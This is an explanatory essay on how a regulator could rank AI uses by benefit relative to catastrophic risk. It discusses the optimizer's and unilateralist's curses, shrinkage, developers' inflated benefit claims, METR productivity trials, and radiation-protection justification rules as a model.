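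If both the true values and the errors follow normal curves, the calculation is simple. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the error. The regulator multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the factor is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the regulator should expect only a fifth of any apparent advantage to be real. If σ is 0.5 instead, the factor rises to 0.5.

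This can change which use comes first. Suppose a regulator compares a medical-imaging model that hospitals have used for years with a new AI agent that runs biology experiments. The agent has the higher estimate, but its estimate is twice as noisy as the imaging model's. All figures in the table are logarithms, except the factor.

| Use | Estimate above average | Error (σ) | Shrinkage factor | Corrected estimate |
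|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology agent | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Imaging model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the correction, the agent looks 4.5 times as good as the average use and the imaging model 2.7 times. After the correction, the agent is about 1.35 times as good and the imaging model 1.65 times, so the imaging model ranks first.

The regulator needs to know how good uses with an estimate this high turn out to be on average. If the prior is accurate, the corrected figure is that average, so choosing the use with the highest corrected figure no longer leads to disappointment on average. An uncorrected estimate, even an unbiased one, is right on average only across all the estimates that analysts might have made of one use.

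When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes estimates too optimistic, which doesn't mean the decisions are bad. Berman, Zhang and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in *Valuing Winners* (2026), using simulations of experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the best performer. No single correction was best for every purpose, but the uncorrected ranking lost the least through wrong choices whenever the options really differed. This result may not carry over to AI uses, because the simulated options had equally noisy results and estimates for AI uses vary in how noisy they are.

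Even when the ranking is correct, a regulator that also applies a test needs to know how good the top-ranked use is. In the earlier example, the drug-design model had a benefit-to-risk ratio of about $3,000 trillion, enough to justify its risk if a catastrophe would destroy 25 years of world output. Suppose it had ranked first among ten equally good uses, with an error of 1. Its true ratio would typically be about $640 trillion, too low to justify the risk of losing even seven years of output.

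### Why dividing by risk makes the curse worse

Suppose a use brings $10 billion a year and adds 1 in a million to the yearly risk, so its true ratio of benefit to risk is $10 billion per millionth. Analysts are equally likely to estimate the risk at 0.1 or 1.9 in a million. Their risk estimates are right on average, but the ratios they calculate are $100 billion and about $5 billion. These average almost $53 billion, more than five times the true ratio.

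Because risk is the denominator, underestimating it can raise the ratio without limit, while overestimating it can't push the ratio below zero. A risk estimate of 0.01 in a million would give a ratio of $1,000 billion. By comparison, doubling the benefit estimate only doubles the ratio.

A ratio also combines the errors of two estimates. If the logarithms of the benefit and the risk each have an independent error of 1, the logarithm of the benefit-to-risk ratio has an error of about 1.41. The top-ranked of ten equally good uses would then typically look almost nine times as good as it is, compared with 4.7 times if only one of the estimates had an error.

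The most serious underestimates probably come from dangers that nobody has thought of. Analysts estimate catastrophic risk by adding up the risk from each way they think a catastrophe could happen, so any way they miss counts as zero. They have had years to find the ways a familiar kind of model could do harm, but little time to do the same for a new kind. The new model may get a lower risk estimate and rank higher because people understand its dangers less well.

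Scoring by subtraction limits how far such a mistake can raise a use in the ranking. With a shadow price of $2 billion per millionth of risk, the use in this example has a true score of $8 billion. If analysts missed the risk entirely, its score would rise only to $10 billion, while its ratio would become infinite. But subtraction can't reveal the missing risk, so if analysts missed a true risk of 100 in a million, the use would still score $10 billion despite doing $190 billion more harm than good.

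The optimizer's curse can also push total risk above the ceiling. Suppose ten uses bring equal benefits and each truly adds 1 unit of risk, with an error of 1 in the logarithm of each risk estimate. A regulator approves the three uses with the lowest risk estimates, which would typically be about 0.21, 0.37 and 0.52 units, or 1.1 in total. The regulator would believe it had kept to a budget of 1.1 units when it had approved 3. A safety margin based on the error of a typical estimate would be too small, because the approved uses are the ones whose risks were underestimated the most.

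### When the most optimistic developer decides

The same kind of selection can happen without a regulator or a ranking. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action separately, so it happens if even one member thinks it is good. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few "could do little harm", and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

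AI companies could face this situation when they decide whether to offer a model as a free download. Suppose several companies have similar models, and the harm from releasing one would exceed the benefit by one standard deviation of the error in the companies' estimates. A single company would wrongly judge the release beneficial 16% of the time. With four companies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it's 82%. Once one company has released its model, the others' caution achieves little. Companies that profit from a release would be even more likely to approve it.

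Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where true values vary as much as the errors do, each of two developers should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. They could also take a majority vote among those able to act, which does almost as well as perfect knowledge in the paper's five-member example. Bostrom and colleagues add that there may be moral reasons to give a vote to everyone the action affects. If the action poses a global risk to third parties, that group includes almost everyone.

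A regulator that decides for all developers in a country would remove the problem there. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws recreates it among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. If each country ranked AI uses separately, a dangerous use could be allowed even if only one country underestimated its risk.

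*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. Catastrophic risk gives a further reason to doubt the historical record, which can't include an action that ended civilisation.

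### Where a prior could come from

Shrinkage requires knowing how much the true ratios vary from use to use, and nobody has measured this for AI. In the example with the biology agent and the imaging model, the correction changes the order only if τ is below about 1.12. If τ were 2, the agent would stay first, with a corrected estimate of 1.2 against the imaging model's 0.94. A regulator could therefore reverse its decision by changing an assumption it has little evidence for.

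Charity evaluators have argued about this problem for years, because they also rank options by benefit per unit of a scarce resource. GiveWell, for example, recommends charities by how much good they do with each dollar. In its 2011 article *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that donors shouldn't rank charities on rough estimates without adjusting them. The article's model of shrinkage is based on mathematics that GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out.

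Karnofsky illustrates the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. An evaluator of charities has no such average to use, and Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare an AI biology agent with other AI models, with other biotechnologies or with new technologies in general. No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so the true risk of earlier models is unknown too.

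The choice has large effects. In a comment on the article, David Barry took an estimate that one kind of charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that this put it in the top 5%. The average charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities spanned a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, or about $260 if they spanned a tenfold range.

Karnofsky goes further, arguing that when very high estimates rest on equally weak evidence, the higher ones should count for less. Suppose ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims that an action is worth 10, but the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 10, the corrected value is about 0.1. If the claim and the error are both 100, it falls to about 0.01.

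The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this result depends on the shape of the prior. Ord agrees that estimates need adjusting, but points out that normal curves (and log-normal ones, in which the logarithm follows a normal curve) don't always fit. For example, some health programmes do harm, and others save so much money that they cost almost nothing per life saved. AI uses may be similar. If a few are thousands of times better than the rest, correcting with a normal curve would mean dismissing their high estimates as errors and rejecting the most valuable uses.

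A regulator could learn part of the prior from the estimates themselves. Suppose two independent teams estimate the ratio of every use. The variance of the difference between their answers for the same use is twice the error variance σ², so if it is 2, σ² is 1. If one team's estimates have a variance of 1.25 across all the uses, the remaining 0.25 reflects real differences between the uses, and dividing 0.25 by 1.25 gives the shrinkage factor of 0.2 used above. This approach fails if both teams overlook the same danger, because their agreement would make the estimates seem more accurate than they are.

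Karnofsky doubts that a formal calculation is usually possible and prefers to rely partly on intuition, though he acknowledges that intuition can become an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. A donor can rely on intuition, but a regulator must be able to defend its decision to a company it has turned down. Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst who writes as Coverage Critic (2019), considers the Bayesian remedy often unrealistic when people poorly understand the uncertainty, as they do with catastrophic AI risk.

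GiveWell corrects the inputs to its calculations. According to its 2023 article *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%, because no other study has reproduced the result and it seems implausibly large. It accepts the results for seasonal malaria medicine almost unchanged, because several good trials found similar effects. AI regulators could likewise correct the inputs to step-by-step models of attacks, since an expert can judge a terrorist's chance of growing a virus more easily than a ratio of benefit to catastrophic risk.

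GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely learns the true values. The adjustments also can't fix a model with the wrong structure. For AI, adjusting the estimates for the steps of a known attack wouldn't reveal an attack that nobody had imagined.

### Rules that depend less on exact ranks

Noah Haber, a critic of GiveWell's methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the plausible range. This penalises uncertainty without requiring a prior. GiveWell objects that a fixed percentile needn't match what anyone believes, and that using one would correct figures it has already adjusted. The ranking can also depend on the percentile chosen: the biology agent still ranks above the imaging model at the 20th percentile (0.66 to 0.58), but below it at the 10th (0.22 to 0.36).

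A regulator could instead sort uses into bands and treat all those in a band as equal, but the bands would have to be very wide. If two estimates each have an error of 1, one ratio must be about ten times the other before the regulator can be 95% confident that it's really higher. The drug model, coding model and chatbot from the first example, with ratios of 3, 2 and 1, would fall into the same band. The regulator could then choose among them on other grounds, such as who bears the risk or how easily a company could withdraw the model. But a higher estimate is still some evidence of a better use, and choosing within a band by lottery would ignore that evidence.

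Capping each use's share of the risk budget reduces the total benefit only slightly. In the worked example with 14 units of risk, the best division gave the drug model 9 units and produced a total benefit of 14. If no use may take more than half the budget, the drug model gets 7 units, the coding model 5.6 and the chatbot 1.4, and the total benefit falls by only 1%, to 13.85. But if the drug model's benefits were really a third of the estimate, the capped division would yield 8.56, compared with 8 for the original one. A cap on estimated risk offers less protection when the risk estimate is wrong, so it would be safer to limit something the regulator can count, such as the number of users.

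The regulator could also give the top-ranked use a small allowance first and increase it only after collecting new evidence. The original estimate is likely to be too high because the use was ranked first on the strength of that estimate. New, independent evidence doesn't have the same bias because it played no part in the ranking. A year of limited use could show whether a drug-design model helps laboratories find drugs.

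That year would reveal much less about catastrophic risk. Even if the risk stayed constant, the regulator would need about 750,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 4 in a million per year. The regulator would have to use more frequent warning signs, such as attempts at misuse or failures of safeguards, to decide whether to increase an allowance. Staging also works only while the regulator can reverse its decision, so a free download would have to come last, if at all.

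## Benefit estimates made by those who stand to gain

The optimizer's curse distorts a ranking even when every estimate is honest. A developer applying for a risk allowance would probably supply its own benefit estimate and would have a strong incentive to inflate it. The best measurements of such inflation come from large public works, because their promoters publish forecasts before construction that can be compared with the results years later.

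*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) uses data on 2,062 public investments of eight types, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. With each type counted equally, construction cost an average of 43% more than forecast, and benefits were 17% lower than forecast. Together these errors make the average forecast ratio of benefit to cost about 72% too high. With an error of that size, a project forecast to produce $1.50 of benefit for each dollar would produce about 87 cents.

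The errors vary by type of project. Rail projects cost 40% more than forecast and brought 34% less benefit. Roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data, cost 24% more than forecast and brought 4% less benefit. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that a typical benefit-cost ratio is 50% to 200% too high, depending on the type of project, but on these figures the ratio for roads is only about 29% too high.

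### Optimism, deception or selection

Forecasters may sincerely expect too much, which psychologists call optimism bias. They may also exaggerate on purpose to get a project approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg has long argued that ordinary mistakes would scatter around zero, so errors that mostly favour the project must come from one of these two causes.

That argument doesn't account for selection. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove that selection alone is enough to make the chosen projects cost more and deliver less than forecast on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse. They say there is substantial evidence of deception, but we can't tell from overruns alone how common it is.

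The size of the overrun also depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) found that 276 Swedish transport projects cost only 4% more on average than the estimate at the final go-ahead. But estimated costs had already risen by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point at which it was ready to start, although half of the projects rose by 20% or less. Swedish governments rarely drop a project once it is in the plan, so the early estimate in effect decides what gets built, and a project's supporters gain most from exaggerating at that stage.

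Other critics reject Flyvbjerg's framing altogether. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that ignores how governments procure large projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, responded by criticizing that paper and listing bad practices, such as mixing inconsistent baselines and removing outliers. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, then argued that the evidence for widespread over-optimism rests on flawed methods, and the two sides never agreed on the cause.

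In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) accepts that the forecasts were biased but disputes that the projects were therefore bad. Flyvbjerg and Bester measure benefit by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers, which is a poor measure of a railway's value to society over its lifetime. Välilä simulated projects with the average errors in the data, and 87.5% of them were still worth more than they cost. Even with the errors for bus rapid transit, the worst type of project, 51% were. These results depend on assumed values for the benefits, which the data don't contain.

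An AI use with an inflated benefit estimate could likewise still be worth its risk. But a small exaggeration can change the result when a use only just passes the test. In the earlier example, the drug-design model had a benefit-to-risk ratio of $3,000 trillion, enough to justify risking 25 years of world output, or $2,500 trillion. If its benefits fell 17% short of the estimate, the average shortfall for public works, the ratio would be $2,490 trillion and the model would fail the test.

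### Why shrinkage doesn't correct exaggeration

Shrinkage assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and that the person making it doesn't respond to the correction. Neither assumption holds when the applicant writes the estimate.

Suppose two developers want the same allowance. One accurately values its use at $10 billion, while the other claims $16 billion for a use worth $8 billion. A regulator who knows that developers often double their figures might halve both claims, to $5 billion and $8 billion. The less valuable use would still win, and the honest developer would learn to double its next claim. If everyone doubled, halving would recover the true values, but then any developer could get ahead by tripling. Each applicant gains by exaggerating slightly more than its rivals, until the danger of being caught outweighs the value of the allowance.

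Developers can also game a more sophisticated correction such as shrinkage. In the earlier comparison, shrinkage cut the biology agent's noisy estimate from 1.5 to 0.3, which put it behind the imaging model at 0.5. The agent's developer could reverse this by inflating its claimed ratio by a factor of slightly more than 2.7. It could also leave the claim unchanged and persuade the regulator that the estimate was as precise as the imaging model's. The shrinkage factor would then rise from 0.2 to 0.5, putting the agent ahead at 0.75. Collecting more estimates from the same developer wouldn't help, because averaging removes noise but not a bias the estimates share.

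### What people believe AI does for them

People can also overestimate a benefit when they aren't trying to win an allowance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts also overestimated the benefit, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

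*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, no longer found a slowdown. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. The true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

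Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, although they had just finished the work and had no product to sell. A regulator relying on users' testimony could make the same mistake in a field with no trials. In METR's (2026) survey about AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

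Gains in speed can also overstate gains in benefit. The survey's respondents estimated that the value of their work increased by only 1.4 to 2 times, well below the increase in speed. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but didn't release proportionally more new software.

### When the optimists were nearly right

In forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, company leaders with a stake in the result were only slightly too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that what these leaders expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18. Experts without such a stake underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it even more. In a December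 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI first solving something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

A regulator who dismissed the companies' forecasts as sales talk would therefore have been less accurate than one who believed them and allowed for some delay. This is good evidence against assuming that every interested party exaggerates by a large factor, but it doesn't show what the same leaders would forecast if a higher forecast won them a larger risk allowance.

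Todd's scoring also concerns capabilities and revenue, neither of which measures social benefit. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Yet Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue can include sales taken from a competitor, and it leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. A company's excellent record of predicting test scores is little evidence that it can predict how many lives a drug-design model will save.

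### How a favourable view lowers the perceived risk

Enthusiasm for a technology may bias estimates of its risk as well as its benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who judged an activity or technology more beneficial also tended to judge it less risky. They suggested that both judgments follow from a general feeling about the technology. Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* by telling people about only the risks or only the benefits. For example, reading that nuclear power had large benefits tended to make people judge it less risky, although the text gave no information about risk. The link between higher perceived benefit and lower perceived risk was also stronger when people had to answer quickly.

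The two errors then compound in a ranking by benefit per unit of risk. The earlier calculation treated them as independent, and the top-ranked of ten equally good uses looked almost nine times better than it was. If the errors instead have a correlation of −0.5, so that overestimates of benefit tend to accompany underestimates of risk, that use looks about 14 times better. A regulator can reduce this effect cheaply by having separate teams estimate benefit and risk without seeing each other's work.

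### Correcting for past errors

In reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg recommends, the forecaster looks up how similar projects turned out and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Given the averages above, a railway with a forecast benefit of $2 per dollar spent would return about $0.94, and a road with a forecast benefit of $1.50 would return $1.16, so the adjustment moves the road ahead of the railway.

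Eliasson cites research showing that cost overruns fell after Britain introduced the method. But every railway receives the same correction, so the method doesn't help planners choose between a good railway and a bad one with an equally attractive forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau likewise argue that a correction improves the choice of projects only between classes whose bias is known in advance.

No such class exists yet for AI, because nobody has systematically compared the promised and actual social benefits of past models. A regulator could start one by recording each developer's claims and using that developer's record to correct its next application. Developers would then benefit in later rounds from having been honest. But a new company would have no record, and a company seeking one very large allowance might not care about later rounds.

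### Outside estimators

Norway requires external reviewers to check the initial cost estimates of infrastructure projects, and research that Eliasson cites found that these reviews greatly reduced overruns. Reviewing AI companies is harder because the companies hold most of the evidence.

A recent assessment at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and concluded that its models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).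 Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment on a question where the evidence allowed several interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could at least see all the evidence itself.

An outside estimator also needs to be financially independent of the applicant. If developers choose and pay their assessors, those known for high benefit estimates will attract more work.

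### Scoring forecasts and penalising exaggeration

Publishing forecasts and scoring them later works well for questions with clear answers, and it shows which forecasters to believe on which subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked survey predictions against results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. On the hacking test Cybench, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

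The answers for social benefits arrive more slowly, if at all. A drug may take ten years to reach patients, and several companies may claim the credit. This weakens any penalty for exaggeration. Suppose a developer gains g for each unit by which it inflates its claim. If the regulator eventually measures the true benefit, which happens with probability q, the developer pays a penalty of k times the square of the exaggeration. Its expected gain from inflating by x is

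gx − qkx²,

which is largest when x = g/(2qk). A bigger penalty reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. If the regulator can measure only one benefit in ten, the developer exaggerates ten times as much as it would if measurement were certain. Companies that would earn more from an allowance have a larger g and exaggerate more, so the ranking shifts towards the most profitable uses even when every company faces the same penalty.

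### Withdrawing an allowance

The regulator could instead grant allowances for a fixed period and withdraw them if the promised benefits fail to appear. Eliasson recommends a similar approach for transport, in which governments investigate more projects than they intend to build, make clear that early approval is not a promise, and cancel the projects that turn out badly. The Swedish government can already stop a project at several points in the planning process, but it seldom does. Voters resent losing a project they were promised, and by then towns and businesses have made plans that depend on it.

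AI products could become just as hard to withdraw once hospitals or software companies relied on them. Making allowances expire unless the developer wins them again would put the burden on the developer, rather than on a regulator with the power to cancel them. Even so, withdrawing a use can't undo the risk people bore while it was running.

Widespread use can also make it impossible to collect the evidence needed to justify withdrawing a use. METR's follow-up study became unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks rather than work without AI, so the study missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Its later pilot avoided this problem by assigning everyone one of two AI models, but that design measures only the difference between the two models. To test whether a use delivers its promised benefit, a regulator should therefore randomise access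 at the start, while some applicants are still waiting and do not yet depend on it.

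## Radiation protection: no exposure without a net benefit

Radiation regulators also have to judge benefits, and the first appraisal they see usually comes from the organisation that wants approval. They follow the justification principle, under which any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) notes that nearly all national rules on radiation protection build on the ICRP's advice.

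### From "positive net benefit" to "more good than harm"

In its 1958 recommendations, ICRP admitted that nobody could yet balance the risks and benefits of radiation properly, because the figures on both were too poor. In 1977 it required the balance anyway, stating in Publication 26 that "No practice shall be adopted unless its introduction produces a positive net benefit". A separate sentence required governments to weigh the harm done by countermeasures such as evacuation against the exposure they prevent. In 2007, Publication 103 replaced both sentences with the single rule about doing more good than harm.

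The net-benefit rule applies to protective measures as well as to exposure. In *Principle of Justification*, Ban gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where protective measures kept doses low but the health of elderly people deteriorated after the evacuation. A similar rule for AI would require a regulator to justify banning a drug-design model as well as approving one.

Neither version requires a regulator to rank the uses of radiation or find the best one. Paragraph 205 of ICRP Publication 103 requires only that the net benefit be positive, and places the search for "the best of all the available alternatives" beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities. ICRP's reason is that radiation is sometimes a small part of the total harm, so the decision depends largely on economic and social questions outside these authorities' field.

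### Why the test comes before the limits

Two further principles apply once a use has passed the net-benefit test. Optimisation means keeping doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. For example, a plant might add shielding until the cost of adding more outweighed the small reduction in dose. Dose limits cap the total dose any one person may receive from regulated sources.

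Regulators measure dose in millisieverts (mSv). The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources. International standards assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5% per sievert, so 1 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The British limit is 1 mSv a year for members of the public and 20 mSv for workers.

The order of the principles matters because a useless product can be very weakly radioactive. If dose limits were the only test, a radioactive brooch with a dose far below every limit would pass. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, rules this out in a guide for governments, *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014). Very weak sources can be exempt from licensing, but only if the practice they belong to is already justified. However, the order isn't completely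 strict. In *Justification and optimization*, the IAEA explains that the decision about whether a practice is justified depends partly on how far an operator can reduce the dose.

Dose limits can reduce the total benefit, and even the total safety, that a regulator achieves. Suppose a company can build a plant at one of two sites. At the first, 100 neighbours would each receive 2 mSv a year, and at the second, 10,000 neighbours would each receive 0.05 mSv a year. The first site would cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year and the second 0.025. A regulator who simply maximised benefit per unit of risk would choose the first site, but the law rules it out because each neighbour would receive twice the dose limit. Cho, Cantone and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection*, trace such restrictions to justice, because the restrictions aim to prevent anyone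 from bearing an unfair burden of risk.

Patients are the main exception to dose limits, because the dose has to be whatever the diagnosis or treatment needs and the person who bears the risk also receives the benefit. Instead, the ICRP asks for justification at three levels: the use of radiation in medicine generally, the particular procedure, and that procedure for the individual patient. Airport X-ray screening is different, because the passengers it exposes may not be the people it protects. The IAEA therefore wants governments to consider such uses with extreme care.

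### Who applies and who decides

Under the IAEA's guide, governments decide strategic questions such as whether to have nuclear power, while a regulator can decide routine proposals such as consumer products. For a routine proposal, the applicant describes the product and its radiation source, estimates how widely people will use it, and appraises its benefits and harms. The appraisal must cover accidents and waste as well as normal use. After an initial review, the regulator passes the case to an advisory body, which might include consumer groups, manufacturers, academics and officials. The body examines the claimed benefits and harms and recommends a decision. The regulator then decides and explains its reasons to the applicant.

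The advisory body exists because a radiation regulator knows about doses but probably has no special competence in judging benefits. IAEA warns that without outside advice, the decision could reflect the decision-maker's personal views. It calls the assessment of benefit "often very subjective" and recommends that the advisory body set its criteria before considering a particular case. That should limit the advisers' bias, but it does little to counter exaggeration by the applicant.

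Britain has put the principle into law, as explained in the government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019). Anyone may apply for a decision on whether a practice is justified, and a minister makes the decision. The minister must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice, so if one department promotes it, another has to judge it. The minister must also consult nine public bodies, including the health, food, nuclear and environmental regulators. Giving false information is an offence, although it would be hard to prosecute someone for an optimistic forecast.

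The legal test is whether the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the "health detriment", meaning the loss of length and quality of life that radiation causes. Benefits can be economic, social, environmental, medical or strategic. According to the guidance, comparing them with the harm is likely to be subjective in most cases. A minister might have to weigh purely economic gains against purely radiological harm, and no method of pricing radiation doses is universally accepted.

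Each decision covers a class of practice, which is a group of uses with broadly similar benefits and harms. A use needs no new decision if it belongs to a class that existed in Britain before 6 February 2018. Whether the government tests a new use for net benefit can therefore depend on how broadly it defines the class.

Anyone with new and important evidence about how well an existing class works or what harm it does may ask for a review. Evidence about a different technique with the same purpose also counts. A first application doesn't have to compare the practice with its alternatives, so a better alternative may matter more after approval than before it. When someone asks for a review, the minister first decides whether the evidence is new and important, and then whether to hold one. A rejected applicant can also try again with new evidence.

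Circumstances can also change the benefit of an exposure without changing the harm from a given dose. In 1969 ICRP generally disapproved of X-raying people for security. A series of aircraft hijackings then increased the danger that X-raying could prevent, and ICRP accepted that airports could justify it for a small proportion of passengers. The dose could be at most 0.01 mSv, and passengers had to be offered a body search instead.

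### Smoke detectors and brooches

Some household smoke detectors contain a small amount of americium, a radioactive metal. Its radiation ionises the air between two electrodes, which lets a weak current flow. Smoke reduces the current, and this sets off the alarm. The IAEA's *Radiation Safety for Consumer Products* lists these detectors among the consumer products sold around the world.

Suppose a smoke detector exposes each resident to 0.001 mSv a year and cuts their yearly risk of dying in a fire by 2 in a million. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the radiation adds 0.05 in a million. The detector prevents 40 times as much risk as it creates, so it easily passes the net-benefit test.

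Now suppose an optical detector, which uses light instead of radiation, cuts the risk of dying in a fire by 1.98 in a million. Choosing the americium detector instead would cut that risk by only another 0.02 in a million and add a radiation risk of 0.05 in a million. The optical detector is better, but the americium detector still passes the test. The IAEA allows regulators to consider alternatives, with caution, but says that a practice should not be found unjustified just because an alternative exists. Alternatives have their own drawbacks and may not bring quite the same benefit.

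International standards presume that frivolous uses of radiation in consumer products are unjustified. The IAEA's guide counts jewellery as frivolous when the radioactive substance is only decorative, as in brooches coloured with uranium. The standards also presume that X-raying people for art or publicity is unjustified. British law bans adding radioactive substances to toys and personal ornaments, as well as importing or exporting such goods.

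This ban doesn't follow from an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Suppose a brooch gives its owner the same 0.001 mSv a year, and the owner values its colour at $5 a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the added risk of 0.05 in a million costs $0.50. The brooch would pass, with a benefit ten times its harm. To reject it, a regulator has to decide that the pleasure of a radioactive ornament counts for little or nothing. That is a value judgement, but making it once for a whole category spares regulators from assessing thousands of trivial products. It also prevents companies from using high sales to prove that a frivolous product is worthwhile.

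### The Rolls-Royce reactor

In March 2026 the British government applied the principle to a small nuclear reactor, a 470-megawatt design by Rolls-Royce SMR. The Nuclear Industry Association, the trade body that submitted the application, argued in *First UK reactor design submitted for justification* that the benefits "would far outweigh any potential risks". Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, agreed.

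*The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* names low-carbon electricity and a more secure energy supply as the main benefits. A first project in Wales could power the equivalent of three million homes and support up to 3,000 jobs on site at the peak of construction. The most exposed members of the public should receive less than 0.3 mSv a year, the British ceiling for a new nuclear facility. At 5% per sievert, that ceiling corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 67,000. The application assumed an average of 10 mSv a year for workers, half the legal limit.

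The government couldn't yet give the price of the electricity or fully quantify the effects of an accident. It cited a study that put the cost of a large nuclear accident in Britain at tens of billions of pounds, but gave no probability for one at this reactor. It therefore never calculated a ratio of benefit to risk.

A pass-or-fail test can work without such a ratio when the margin is wide enough. Suppose a reactor brings a net benefit of £100 million a year and an accident would cost £50 billion. The reactor would pass unless the yearly chance of an accident exceeded 1 in 500, so a regulator doesn't need to know whether it is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. A ranking of several reactors could depend on that difference.

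The public consultation drew 50 responses. Several people pointed out that Britain has no permanent underground store for its most dangerous nuclear waste. The government agreed, but said it was looking for a site and that interim storage could continue safely for several decades. It also accepted that the small reactor would produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than Britain's large ones, and considered the increase acceptable. Five responses cited research or academics' views on the health risks of nuclear energy. The government answered that its expert committee had consistently found no clear evidence of radiation harming people who live near nuclear sites.

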